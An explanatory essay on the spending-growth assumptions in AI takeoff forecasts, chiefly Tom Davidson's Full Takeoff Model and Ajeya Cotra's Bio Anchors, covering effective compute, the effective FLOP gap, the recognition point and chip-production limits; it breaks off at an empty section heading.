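# Growth-rate assumptions in AI takeoff models and the historical investment surges behind them

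## How spending growth enters a takeoff forecast

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. Researchers estimate its length with numerical models, many of which need a figure for how fast companies and governments will increase their spending on computer chips and research. Modellers take this figure from recent trends or from past episodes in which a country or an industry raised spending very quickly, such as munitions production in the Second World War. Their choice can change a forecast by several years.

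Much of the vocabulary comes from the researcher Tom Davidson, whose *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. The report weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so diagnosing a leak counts even though a plumber repairs it by hand. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes the AI requires, and could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. The definition therefore concerns what AI could do, and adoption may lag well behind.

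The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary, as Davidson admits. In the summary that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published, he explains that 5% could come from a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He values 20% at roughly $10 trillion a year, because workers receive about half of the world's $100 trillion or so in annual output, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. He also considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, for instance by the time annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He gives the task measure priority because output can trail far behind capability if factories and equipment hold it back.

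### Effective compute and the time to cross a gap

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Algorithms improve, so a developer in 2025 gets more out of each operation than a developer in 2020 did. Effective compute adjusts for this by counting the FLOP a developer would have needed to train the same system with the algorithms of a base year, which for Davidson is 2020. If one FLOP with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten with 2020 algorithms, it counts as ten.

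The effective compute in a training run is then a product of three quantities:

effective compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the growth rates add up in the same way. With g for the growth rate of a quantity:

g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

Spending enters the forecast most directly through this identity. An extra percentage point of spending growth adds as much to effective compute as an extra point of progress in chips or algorithms.

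Suppose a weaker AI system and a stronger one differ only in the effective compute needed to train them. The time between them is the gap in effective compute, usually measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), divided by the number of orders of magnitude effective compute grows per year. If the gap is n orders of magnitude and effective compute grows at a constant, continuously compounded annual rate g, the time in years is n × ln(10) / g, or about 2.3n/g.

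Davidson gives the example of a gap of six orders of magnitude, a factor of one million. He assumes that spending grows 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency 40% each, for a total of 110%. The natural logarithm of one million is about 13.8, and dividing that by 1.1 gives 12.6 years to cross the gap. If spending didn't grow, the total would fall to 80% and the crossing would take 17.3 years. If spending grew 60% a year, it would take 9.9 years. Doubling spending growth saves less than three years because spending contributes only 30 of the original 110 percentage points.

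The method makes the strong assumption that every advance in algorithms works like a multiplier on compute, and it does not treat data and training environments as separate inputs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to earlier forecasts of this kind because he expected some shift in method that nobody could express as a multiplier. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews that objection and finds no such shift so far. This gives the framework some support, though it can hardly settle what happens nearer to full automation.

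### Continuous rates, annual rates and doubling times

The rates in the example are continuous, so a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) after t years. A continuous rate of 40% gives e^0.4 = 1.49 after one year, which most people would call 49% annual growth. The doubling time is ln(2)/g (about 0.69/g), which is 1.7 years at 40%. The continuous and annual figures are nearly equal below about 10%, but the gap widens quickly above that.

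| Continuous rate | Increase after one year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 23 years | 77 years |
| 22% | 25% | 3.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 28% | 32% | 2.5 years | 8.2 years |
| 40% | 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 84% | 132% | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| 110% | 200% | 8 months | 2.1 years |

Modellers prefer continuous rates because only these can be added. Davidson's 30%, 40% and 40% give growth by a factor of 3.0 a year if read as continuous rates, but only about 2.55 (1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4) if read as annual ones. Misreading the units this way would move the crossing from 12.6 years to 14.8, a delay nearly as long as a real disagreement about spending might cause.

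Figures for current AI spending usually come as annual multiples and need the same treatment. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026), a page on which that research institute collects its trend data, the AI developer Anthropic is increasing its spending on compute fourfold a year and its rival OpenAI threefold. The continuous equivalents are 139% and 110%. (A company's whole compute bill also covers more than its largest training run, so neither number belongs in the identity without adjustment.)

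### The effective FLOP gap

The gap that matters for takeoff is what Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess is about four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he would not be surprised by one order of magnitude or by eight.

Davidson has no direct measurement of the gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do nearly all of them, and the indirect evidence conflicts. Comparisons between human brains suggest a narrow gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, he estimates that a brain with 10% more computing power has an IQ about 4.5 points higher, so a tenfold increase would add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. He thinks that would be enough to go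 from under 20% of tasks to nearly all. Under the scaling rule he uses, training compute rises with the square of a model's size, so a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much. This puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. But AI has very uneven abilities. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. An AI with a few such strengths might take over a fifth of cognitive work long before it had anything like general competence, which would make the gap wider than the brain comparison implies.

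Evidence from language models suggests a larger figure. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute to train than GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. That makes five orders of magnitude, which he lowers to four because newer training methods get more out of each FLOP. He gets a similar range from extrapolated scores on language benchmarks, where passing 90% on the hardest test takes four or five orders of magnitude more compute than on the easiest. He expects a wider spread for economic tasks because they vary more than benchmark questions.

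Some tasks may also require a different kind of training, with slower feedback. A model learning to complete a sentence gets feedback immediately, while a model learning to run a project might get it only after a month. If ten-second feedback is enough for the first 20% of tasks and the rest need month-long feedback, that difference alone makes the gap more than five orders of magnitude.

However, firms may find it hard to automate half a job, and may reorganise work only when AI can do almost all of it. AI would then reach the 20% threshold late and 100% soon after, so the gap would shrink.

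The compute needed for full automation limits how large the gap between 20% and full automation can be. Davidson's median estimate for full automation is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the largest public training run by July 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24, so the gap could not exceed twelve orders of magnitude. He judged the AI of that time to be far from 20% automation, which lowers the limit further. His estimate of the gap would fall to two or three orders of magnitude if full automation needed only 10^30 FLOP, and rise to five or six if it needed 10^38 or more.

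The estimated gap of four orders of magnitude is a weighted average of impressions, so it is less reliable than the arithmetic built on it. At the 110% growth rate of the worked example, a gap of one order of magnitude takes 2.1 years to cross and a gap of eight takes 16.7, so uncertainty about the gap affects the forecast more than many disagreements about spending do.

### Bio Anchors: a spending schedule fixed in advance

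Ajeya Cotra (2020) asked in which year a developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is generally called Bio Anchors. Davidson built on its model, which is a useful starting case because its spending path has no recognition point, that is, no moment when major actors see what AI is worth and begin to spend faster.

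To estimate the amount of computation required, she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and developed six hypotheses about what "training" a brain involves. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* (2022) lists their medians, which range from about 10^28 FLOP, if the right comparison is one brain growing from birth to age 32, to about 10^41, if it is all the neural activity in evolutionary history. To estimate how much computation would be affordable, she projected the three factors of the identity forward from 2025.

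Davidson restates her best-guess projections as growth rates:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years, a rate of 28%, until it reaches 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), a ceiling she drew from past megaprojects. After that it grows at 3%.
- FLOP per dollar also doubles every 2.5 years, until it nears a maximum.
- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, depending on the hypothesis, which is again about 28%. It too has a maximum.

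The three rates add up to 84% at first, then to 59% once spending reaches its ceiling. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 11 years at the early rate and, in Davidson's rounding, 15 at the later one. Slower spending growth accounts for the entire difference. A crossing that began five years before spending reached the ceiling would take about 13.5 years.

In Davidson's summary, the ceiling in this schedule corresponds to a training run of about $200 billion. He puts the largest run of 2030 at about $4 billion, in line with Cotra's projections. At 28% growth, spending would take 14 years to rise fiftyfold from that level to the ceiling. The early pace would therefore hold until about 2044, and the slower pace would matter mainly for people who expect takeoff after that.

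Epoch AI and Davidson differ slightly on the early growth rate. Epoch AI puts the doubling time of spending after 2025 at two years, while Davidson puts it at 2.5. A two-year doubling time corresponds to a rate of about 35%, which would shorten the 11-year crossing to a little over 10 years. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the gap.

Cotra's larger error was in algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten compares her inputs and Davidson's with later figures from Epoch AI, some of them projections, and finds both authors fairly close on spending and the price of compute. But both greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30% a year where the later figure is 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 result halved every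 16 months, and then assumed slower progress because a transformative system would be harder to optimise for directly. In the later figures, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and at that pace four orders of magnitude take just under four years. Underestimating algorithmic progress can therefore make a forecast date wrong by a wide margin even when the spending estimate is nearly right.

Still, Cotra's assumptions have spending grow at the same 28% whether AI does almost nothing of commercial value or is already adding trillions of dollars to the economy, which is an odd description of how people invest. Davidson instead assumed that spending on training runs, and on research that improves chips and algorithms, accelerates once major actors recognise AI's potential. He also let AI speed up its own development by taking over part of that research and by enlarging the economy that funds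 it.

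## What happens to spending before and at the recognition point

Davidson splits the future of AI spending into two periods. In the first, companies and governments raise spending at about the recent pace or more slowly. The second starts at the recognition point, which he calls "wake-up", when major actors begin spending as fast as they can. The Full Takeoff Model (FTM), the simulation behind his report, has a set of growth rates for each period and a rule for switching between them.

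### Spending before recognition

Spending on hardware research grows the slowest. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects yearly spending on semiconductor research, about $70 billion when he wrote, to keep growing at 4–5% after inflation, down from about 10% in earlier decades. The slowdown affects chips only gradually, because FLOP per dollar in his model depends on cumulative research, which a single year changes very little. From data on graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, he estimates that FLOP per dollar doubles about five times whenever cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research grew 5.4% a year in that period, and FLOP per dollar grew 28%. If cumulative research grew 4.5% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow only 23%, doubling every three years.

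Research specifically on AI chips is a small part of that $70 billion and has probably grown faster than the total. Davidson thinks this narrower category matters more in the short run, when designers can still adapt existing chip technology to AI. He expects the broader category to matter more once they need new kinds of computing. His 4–5% growth rate may therefore be too low for the first several years.

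For software research, Davidson assumes growth of about 20% a year. The figure comes from Tamay Besiroglu, who used the number of people publishing papers as a proxy for research effort. Between 2012 and 2020, effort grew about 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson chose the computer vision figure for consistency, because he had also used it to estimate how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. The choice is open to question, since natural language processing produced today's leading models.

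Spending on the largest training run grows less steadily. Davidson starts from PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022 for about $10 million, and expects the largest run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion. That 400-fold rise is a continuous growth rate of 75% a year, or a doubling every 11 months. He expects the world's stock of AI computing capacity to grow only about fivefold over the same years, so most of the rise must come from developers using a larger share of it for a single run. After 2030 he holds that share constant until recognition, so the largest run grows only as fast as world capacity.

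Davidson thinks one run could realistically use about 10% of a year's worldwide computation, for instance by occupying 30% of all capacity for four months. The largest run of 2022 was three or four orders of magnitude below that limit, and he expects the gap to shrink to one or two by 2030. These figures depend on an estimate of world capacity that Drew Lohn, a researcher at the think tank CSET, made in about ten hours. Davidson says the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

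Recognition then changes four growth rates:

| Input | Before recognition | After recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research spending | Grows 4–5% a year | Grows much faster |
| Software research spending | Grows about 20% a year | Grows slightly faster |
| World computing capacity | Grows about fivefold from 2022 to 2030 | Grows as fast as chip production can expand |
| Share of capacity in the largest run | Rises about 80-fold by 2030, then stays constant | Rises again towards about 10% |

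FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency grow faster after the recognition point only because research spending does. A given increase in research yields the same amount of progress as before.

In the FTM, recognition speeds up growth in spending on the largest training runs, but not to its historical rate. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put that growth at about half an order of magnitude a year over the previous decade, a continuous rate of 115%. In the model, the rate falls to 75% until 2030 and to roughly 20% after that, and recognition then lifts it to an initial 97%. The surge in training budgets therefore depends on the slowdown in the early 2030s, for which Davidson gives no specific cause. If developers kept to the 75% path, recognition would do little to training budgets at first and would mainly affect chip production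 and research.

### The argument for a surge

Davidson first claims that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. World output was about $85 trillion when he wrote, and he thinks such AI could double it more than once. He also gives a simpler calculation for AI that performs 20% of cognitive tasks. If the people who did those tasks move to the remaining 80%, each remaining task has 25% more workers (100/80 = 1.25). If capital grows in proportion, output rises by 25%, or about $20 trillion.

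This figure is twice the $10 trillion he gets by counting wages alone. He notes that it could be half as large, because AI of this kind doesn't automate physical labour, or twice as large, because AI may do the automated tasks better and do more of them. Physical equipment also limits the gains. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold, which is still far more than the argument requires, until technology improves or the stock of equipment grows.

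Davidson compares this potential with actual investment, which was 100 to 10,000 times smaller. The whole semiconductor industry earned about $550 billion a year, perhaps $20 billion of it from AI chips. Research on AI chips cost a few billion, and he guessed that developers spent $10–100 billion on software workers for advanced AI. He had not examined these numbers closely, and growth since then has narrowed the gap.

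Davidson says that governments of powerful countries, leaders of large technology companies and militaries must then notice what AI could do, at the latest when it produces tens of trillions of dollars. He expects them to notice much earlier, once impressive demonstrations show that AI could take over large parts of cognitive work. He grants that governments, chipmakers and investors already considered AI important, but argues from their spending that they seriously underestimated what it could do.

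This is the weakest step, because competition could pass most of AI's benefits on to customers and leave developers and their investors with little. Davidson calls the absence of profit incentives a significant weakness of his report. He says AI firms might struggle to capture the value they create and be unable to raise the money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after many important actors have recognised AI's potential. The largest run would then stay close to its assumed 2030 level, with no surge in training after recognition.

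Finally, he assumes that the actors who recognise AI's value will expand investment as quickly as possible until it reaches trillions of dollars a year. He expects the supply of chips to limit this growth, since customers would want more than manufacturers could design and build. He therefore treats growth in worldwide spending on computation as growth in the number of chips, and leaves out any rise in their price. Actual budgets could grow faster than the model's spending, because customers who bid twice as much for the same chips would double their spending without getting more computation.

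The argument makes a large rise in spending plausible if developers can earn enough from AI to pay for it, but when the rise comes and how sudden it is depend on the trigger.

### The 6% trigger

According to a critic who examined the model's code, the FTM switches to the faster rates when AI automates 6% of cognitive tasks. The model's mathematical summary, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, defines recognition more generally, as the year when people see AI's economic potential and start investing more. By Davidson's wage calculation, 6% of cognitive work is worth about $3 trillion a year. Moving the displaced workers to other tasks would raise output by about 6.4%, or a little over $5 trillion. Both figures are several times the semiconductor industry's revenue in his data, so the threshold is high enough to get investors' attention, but they are well below the tens of trillions at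 which he thinks investors would be certain to notice.

The threshold stands in for people's judgement, which they could base on other evidence. Davidson expects demonstrations to persuade them early, but he acknowledges in his slides that the model has no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it. The model therefore can't distinguish investors who react to a demonstration from those who wait for revenue. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's draft objected to the missing delays and asked him to model them explicitly. If the delay were long, cautious investors might not respond until AI could do far more than 6% of tasks.

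The critic also found that, oddly, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks makes the recognition date in the FTM earlier. If full automation needs 1,000 times more effective compute than Davidson's best guess, but the requirement for 20% automation stays the same, AI reaches 6% automation, and investment accelerates, about 2.5 years earlier.

This happens because the model calculates the requirement for every level of automation from only two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the effective FLOP gap. It divides the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, into seven equal steps. The requirement for 20% automation is seven steps below the one for full automation, the requirement for 10% is 8.5 steps below, and the requirement for 5% is 9.5 steps below. Widening the gap makes every step longer, including the steps below 20%.

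| Tasks automated | Requirement with Davidson's best guesses (FLOP) | Requirement with harder full automation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

In the harder case, the gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the requirement for 5% automation falls by a factor of about twelve. The 5% requirement can fall even when the 20% requirement rises. If the requirement for full automation rises by 3.5 orders of magnitude and the gap widens by three, AI needs three times as much compute for 20% automation but just over a quarter as much for 5%.

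Davidson doesn't argue that a wide gap implies the easier tasks are spread out too. It might reasonably do so, since it would show that tasks vary greatly in difficulty, but new evidence about the hardest tasks often has no bearing on the easiest. The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% are fixed fractions of the 20% requirement, and the anomaly disappeared. The rewrite also matters in the opposite case, where some technique takes AI from 20% to full automation with almost no extra compute. Davidson's version then delays recognition by three years and brings full automation forward by a little over one year. In the rewritten version, the date of recognition doesn't change and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts less than a year in both.

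In Davidson's forecast, recognition comes around 2034, according to the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. His best guess is that AI will reach 20% automation in about 2036 and full automation in about 2040, so recognition comes roughly two years before takeoff begins.

A rough calculation shows that the growth rates before recognition largely determine this date. Davidson's projections imply that a $4 billion run in 2030 would use about 8 × 10^29 FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms. Reaching 5% automation requires nearly five times that. World capacity grows about 20% a year, FLOP per dollar 23% and algorithmic efficiency 25%, so effective compute grows 68% a year and reaches the requirement in a little over two years. That puts the trigger in 2032 or 2033, close to the simulated date.

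Faster technical progress therefore brings recognition forward even if investors are no quicker to notice AI's value. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of the model's inputs, moves full automation from about 2040 to 2030. One reason it gives is that effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, while the original model used about 2.5-fold. Getting from the largest run of mid-2022 to the 5% requirement takes about 15 years at 2.5-fold a year, but less than six at 12-fold.

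### Gradual, staggered and sudden recognition

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses a single recognition date as a modelling convenience. It argues that recognition is actually gradual, had already begun by 2023 and would intensify.

A sudden jump in growth on a single date is a good approximation of a steady climb if the date falls at the climb's midpoint and the forecast covers the whole climb. Suppose growth in hardware research spending climbs steadily from 5% to 17% over four years. By the end, annual spending has risen by the same amount as if growth had jumped from 5% to 17% after two years. The approximation is poor when takeoff begins partway through the climb, because some of the acceleration then comes before takeoff and some during it.

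Separate recognition dates for different actors would change the forecast more, because they control different inputs. AI developers can put more of their chips into one training run and hire more software researchers. Expanding world capacity requires chipmakers to commit money to factories years in advance, and governments may have to subsidise them. If developers recognised AI's value first, training budgets could grow rapidly without any increase in chip production, since about three quarters of their initial growth after recognition comes from the rising share of world capacity they use. But that share has a limit, and if chipmakers still hadn't expanded when it was reached, growth would drop sharply.

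Davidson considered measuring takeoff from the moment when more than 30% of world leaders are convinced that AI will be transformative. He found no straightforward way to forecast this, because it would require translating the leaders' opinions into a quantity in the model, such as the share of tasks automated. The same difficulty would affect any separate date for governments.

Recognition could also fade. AI might automate a set of easy tasks and then stall for lack of good data on harder ones, and investors who had expected more could cut back. Full automation would then arrive later, even if it needed no more compute than Davidson assumes. His growth rates don't allow for such a reversal. Once AI passes the threshold, spending keeps accelerating until it reaches a ceiling.

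In the FTM, recognition makes spending grow faster from its existing level, so the model doesn't let a government double the hardware research budget overnight. Davidson worries that this makes the model too conservative. Faster growth in annual research spending takes more than ten years to show up fully in FLOP per dollar, because decades of earlier research dominate the cumulative total. A sudden jump in the level of spending would shorten that delay.

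The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Assume that hardware research spending had always grown 5% a year before recognition, that it grows 17% a year afterwards, and that FLOP per dollar doubles 5.2 times for every doubling of cumulative research. FLOP per dollar then increases as follows:

| Time after recognition | No change in spending growth | Faster growth only | Faster growth after an immediate doubling |
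|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 5 years | 3.7-fold | 5.6-fold | 21-fold |

Over three years, roughly the length of Davidson's median takeoff, the higher growth rate makes hardware only slightly better than it would otherwise be. Doubling the budget at the start more than doubles the result, but this gain of about a third of an order of magnitude, though useful, is small compared with the gap of four orders of magnitude. These figures probably overstate the benefit, since researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and returns fall as chips approach physical limits.

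Developers would have a strong financial reason for a jump in spending. One about to spend $1 trillion on computation could gain by spending up to $500 billion, seven times the semiconductor industry's research budget in Davidson's data, to double FLOP per dollar. But skilled people are harder to find than money. His best precedent is the covid-19 pandemic, when the number of related research papers rose almost 100-fold between January and June 2020. He took this as evidence that scientists can and will change fields quickly, though he doubted that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as established experts. Covid research also started from a tiny base, whereas chip research is already a large industry.

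Some models allow an immediate jump in spending. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* presents a model of AI and the economy in which, under the default settings, 20% of world output immediately goes to AI. Epoch AI lists this among the model's unrealistic predictions. A plausible jump lies between that and the FTM's zero, and Davidson's evidence does little to narrow the range.

### Recognition as a cause of restraint

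All these versions assume that people who understand AI's potential will want more of it, sooner. But those people may also conclude that it is dangerous. A government that expects AI to transform military power has reason both to fund it and to control it, and a developer worried about losing control of a system may delay the next one. Owners of recently built plants could also lobby against technology that would make the plants obsolete, and workers who expect to lose their jobs would have reason to join them.

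Davidson allows for restraint mainly in the use of AI. He writes that regulation and safety concerns could keep capable systems out of most of the economy for decades, which would slow AI's effects without slowing its development. He expects no large regulatory delays in AI research or chip manufacturing, the industries that drive further progress. The forecast depends on this assumption because limits on training or chip factories would directly reduce the growth rates that recognition is supposed to raise. Limits on use could also reduce those rates indirectly, since developers barred from selling AI services would have less revenue to invest. His model leaves out this effect because it doesn't connect investment with profit.

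How much delay restraint causes depends on what people stop doing. In Davidson's worked example, where spending grows 30% a year and chips and algorithms 40% each, crossing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 12.6 years. If developers held spending on the largest run constant for two years while chips and algorithms kept improving, the crossing would take about 13.1 years, roughly six months longer.

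During a complete two-year halt to large training runs, no one would train a more capable system, but chips and algorithms could keep improving. Even with the same budget, the first run after the halt would use about five times as much effective compute as the last one before it. If developers had set aside money during the halt for a larger budget, the run would use nine times as much, and this single jump in AI progress would undo much of the delay.

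*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* examines this problem through what it calls overhangs, or room for rapid improvement that developers have not yet used. The model assumes that takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, so reducing one overhang increases others. For example, if developers reach that level with less hardware, they must have better algorithms, and they have more room left to add hardware. Unused gains in software efficiency affect the speed of takeoff most, because they are large and developers can use them up quickly. The model shows how a pause could backfire but does not estimate how likely that is. The risk would be smaller if the pause also covered research and chip production, since less unused progress would accumulate.

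The timing of recognition also matters for restraint. On Davidson's best guesses, governments would have about six years between recognition and full automation, but takeoff would begin after the first two. He notes that a faster takeoff leaves people less time to respond to evidence of danger. One way to avoid a very sudden takeoff is to enlarge training runs early, so that developers are already using most available computing capacity before AI becomes highly capable. But he warns that larger runs might cause recognition, bring full automation forward by many years and leave less time for safety work.

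## How fast each kind of spending grows after recognition

The Full Takeoff Model (FTM) needs four growth rates for the period after recognition. One of them applies to the concentration share, which is the fraction of the world's computing capacity that developers use for the single largest training run. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these values, all of them continuous rates:

| Input | Central rate | Plausible range | Doubling time at the central rate |
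|---|---|---|---|
| World chip output | 22% | 10–40% | 3.2 years |
| Concentration share | About 75%, until it reaches a limit | 55–450% | 11 months |
| Hardware research | 17% | 8–35% | 4.1 years |
| Software research | 25% | 15–40% | 2.8 years |

Davidson calls these numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He keeps two significant figures to avoid losing information, but says one would better reflect the uncertainty. He also expects the rates to be high or low together, because whatever makes people spend heavily on chip research would probably make them spend heavily on software and training runs too.

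### Chip production

To estimate how fast the world could expand chip production if it tried as hard as possible, Davidson collected several comparisons and judged what range of growth each one supports. He then averaged the midpoints of three ranges:

| Comparison | Judged range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker | 15–30% | 22.5% |
| Growth of munitions production in wartime | 20–30% | 25% |
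| Time needed to build a chip factory | 10–25% | 17.5% |

The average is 21.7%, which he rounds to 22%. He weights the three equally because he finds none much more informative than the others. He leaves out revenue growth in the whole semiconductor industry, which he puts at 5–20%, because weak demand had held it back. He also leaves out the market for AI chips, which was growing about 30% a year, because he thinks most of that growth came from switching production from other chips to AI chips.

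The result doesn't depend much on this selection. Adding the semiconductor industry would lower the average to 19%, and dropping any one of the three comparisons would leave it between 20% and 24%. Davidson's adjustments to the data matter more. He cut the top of the munitions range from 45% to 30%, for example, because semiconductors have a far more complicated supply chain and manufacturers can't refit ordinary factories to make advanced chips. Averaging the midpoints of the unadjusted ranges would have given 26%.

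To convert construction time into a growth rate, Davidson also assumes that the number of factories doubles in the time it takes to build one, as if each factory's staff could help set up another while training its workers. He calls this assumption aggressive, so he lowered the range.

He would be surprised by growth below 10%, which seems very slow for a world doing its best to make more chips. Growth above 40% would also surprise him, because production would then double in less than 21 months even though the process is complex and needs specialised workers.

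The central rate of 22% a year is only slightly higher than the 20% he expects before recognition, which comes from his projection that AI computing capacity will grow fivefold between 2022 and 2030. That projection covers graphics processors sold as separate units, whose output can rise without new factories if manufacturers make fewer chips of other kinds. The 22% is based mainly on evidence about how fast producers can expand total output. If manufacturers expanded their factories and also kept switching them to AI chips, AI capacity could grow faster than 22% for a while.

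### Counting chips and researchers, not prices

Davidson's spending rates describe real inputs, meaning numbers of chips and amounts of research, and leave out any rise in prices.

If manufacturers ship 25% more chips in a year and scarcity doubles the price of each chip, buyers spend 2.5 times as much. In continuous rates, spending grows 92% and FLOP per dollar falls 69%, so computation grows about 22%, before any improvement in the chips themselves. Davidson gets the same total more simply by treating spending as the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as the computation each chip performs. Adding the 92% to his forecast for chip quality would wrongly count the price rise as extra computing power.

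Research budgets have the same problem. If a chip company doubles salaries to hire engineers away from a rival, its payroll rises but the world does no more research. Davidson therefore adjusts research spending for inflation and, in the summary Open Philanthropy published, says he is forecasting inputs adjusted for quality. A physicist who moves into chip design and is half as productive as an experienced designer would count as half a designer. This is one reason he forecasts slower growth than investors' willingness to pay might suggest.

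The research rates also exclude work done by AI, which the FTM calculates separately. They cover human researchers and their ordinary equipment. The model multiplies the two contributions, so if people double their research effort and automation doubles what that effort achieves, total research input rises fourfold. Including AI in the 17% or 25% would count it twice. The separation isn't perfect, because once AI speeds up economic growth, hardware researchers get more equipment in the model than the 17% rate implies.

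These definitions make it hard to check the rates against published figures. For example, Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is a continuous rate of 119%, but it includes improvements in the chips as well as growth in their number, so it isn't directly comparable with 22%.

### The burst from concentrating chips in one run

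Spending on the largest run grows at the sum of two of these rates:

g(spending on the largest run) = g(world chip output) + g(concentration share)

With Davidson's central values, growth is 22% + 75% = 97%. It falls to 22% once the concentration share reaches its limit of about 10% of world capacity.

He estimates the share's growth rate from the years 2012 to 2018, when the computation in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, or 210% a year. He subtracts 30 percentage points for cheaper computation and another 30 for growth in world spending on chips. That leaves 150% a year for the share itself, or a factor of ten every 18 months.

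He expects slower growth after recognition because the engineering becomes harder. Developers have to spread one training run efficiently over many more chips, and manufacturers may have to change their production lines to make more AI chips. How long either would take is unknown.

The report gives two figures for the slower rate. In the detailed discussion, Davidson guesses that the share will rise tenfold every two years, a rate of about 110%. When he adds up training spending, he uses 75%, which is closer to tenfold every three years. He doesn't explain the change. The summary mixes the two figures, describing growth of "~3X per year" as a rate of 72%, but a rate of 72% only slightly more than doubles the share each year, and tripling it takes 110%. The total of 97% is correct only with the 75% figure. With 110%, spending on the largest run would initially grow 132% a year.

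The choice affects how long the burst lasts. Davidson also finds it conceivable that the share could rise 100-fold in a single year, a rate of about 450%, or take four years to rise tenfold, a rate of about 55%. The time needed to reach the limit is:

| Room for the share to grow | At 55% | At 75% | At 110% | At 450% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 6 months |
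| 100-fold | 8.4 years | 6.1 years | 4.2 years | 1 year |
| 1,000-fold | 12.6 years | 9.2 years | 6.3 years | 1.5 years |

Davidson's estimates of the room left for growth also vary. He gives one to three orders of magnitude in one place and one to four in another, with the lower end more likely. He expects one to three orders of magnitude to remain if takeoff begins (at 20% automation) before 2030, and one or two if it begins later. The FTM's median is about one order of magnitude.

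If the largest run's share can rise tenfold and growth is 75%, the burst lasts about three years. Spending on the largest run rises 20-fold in that time, because the higher share multiplies it by ten and extra chips double it. At 22% growth alone, the same increase would take more than 13 years.

A burst of fixed size matters most when the effective FLOP gap is small. In the summary's simplified calculation, which leaves out automation, effective compute grows about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year during the burst and 0.4 afterwards. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, the burst covers one of them and the other three take about eight years. If the gap is two, the burst covers half of it and crossing the gap takes two or three years.

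This calculation assumes that the whole burst falls within takeoff, but in Davidson's central forecast, recognition comes about two years before AI can automate 20% of tasks. At 75% a year, the share would grow 4.5-fold in those two years, using up about two thirds of one order of magnitude. Takeoff would then begin with only about a year of the burst left. Takeoff would get the full effect only if the share had more room to grow or recognition came later.

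The burst could be far more abrupt. Davidson imagines one large actor making a deal with TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia to buy most of a year's output, then training a model with 100 times the computation of any earlier model. If the effective FLOP gap were a factor of 100 or less, that single run could cross it. This is more likely if powerful AI turns out to be easy to build. AI would then reach 20% automation while the largest run still used a tiny share of the world's chips, and the gap would probably be small too.

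Larger runs before takeoff would reduce this risk. Suppose the limit is 10% of world capacity and the largest run uses 0.1% when AI reaches 20% automation. Runs could then grow 100-fold without any new chips. If developers had already raised the share to 1%, runs could grow only tenfold. The earlier growth would help AI reach 20% automation sooner, but it would make takeoff itself less sudden.

### Hardware research and its long delay

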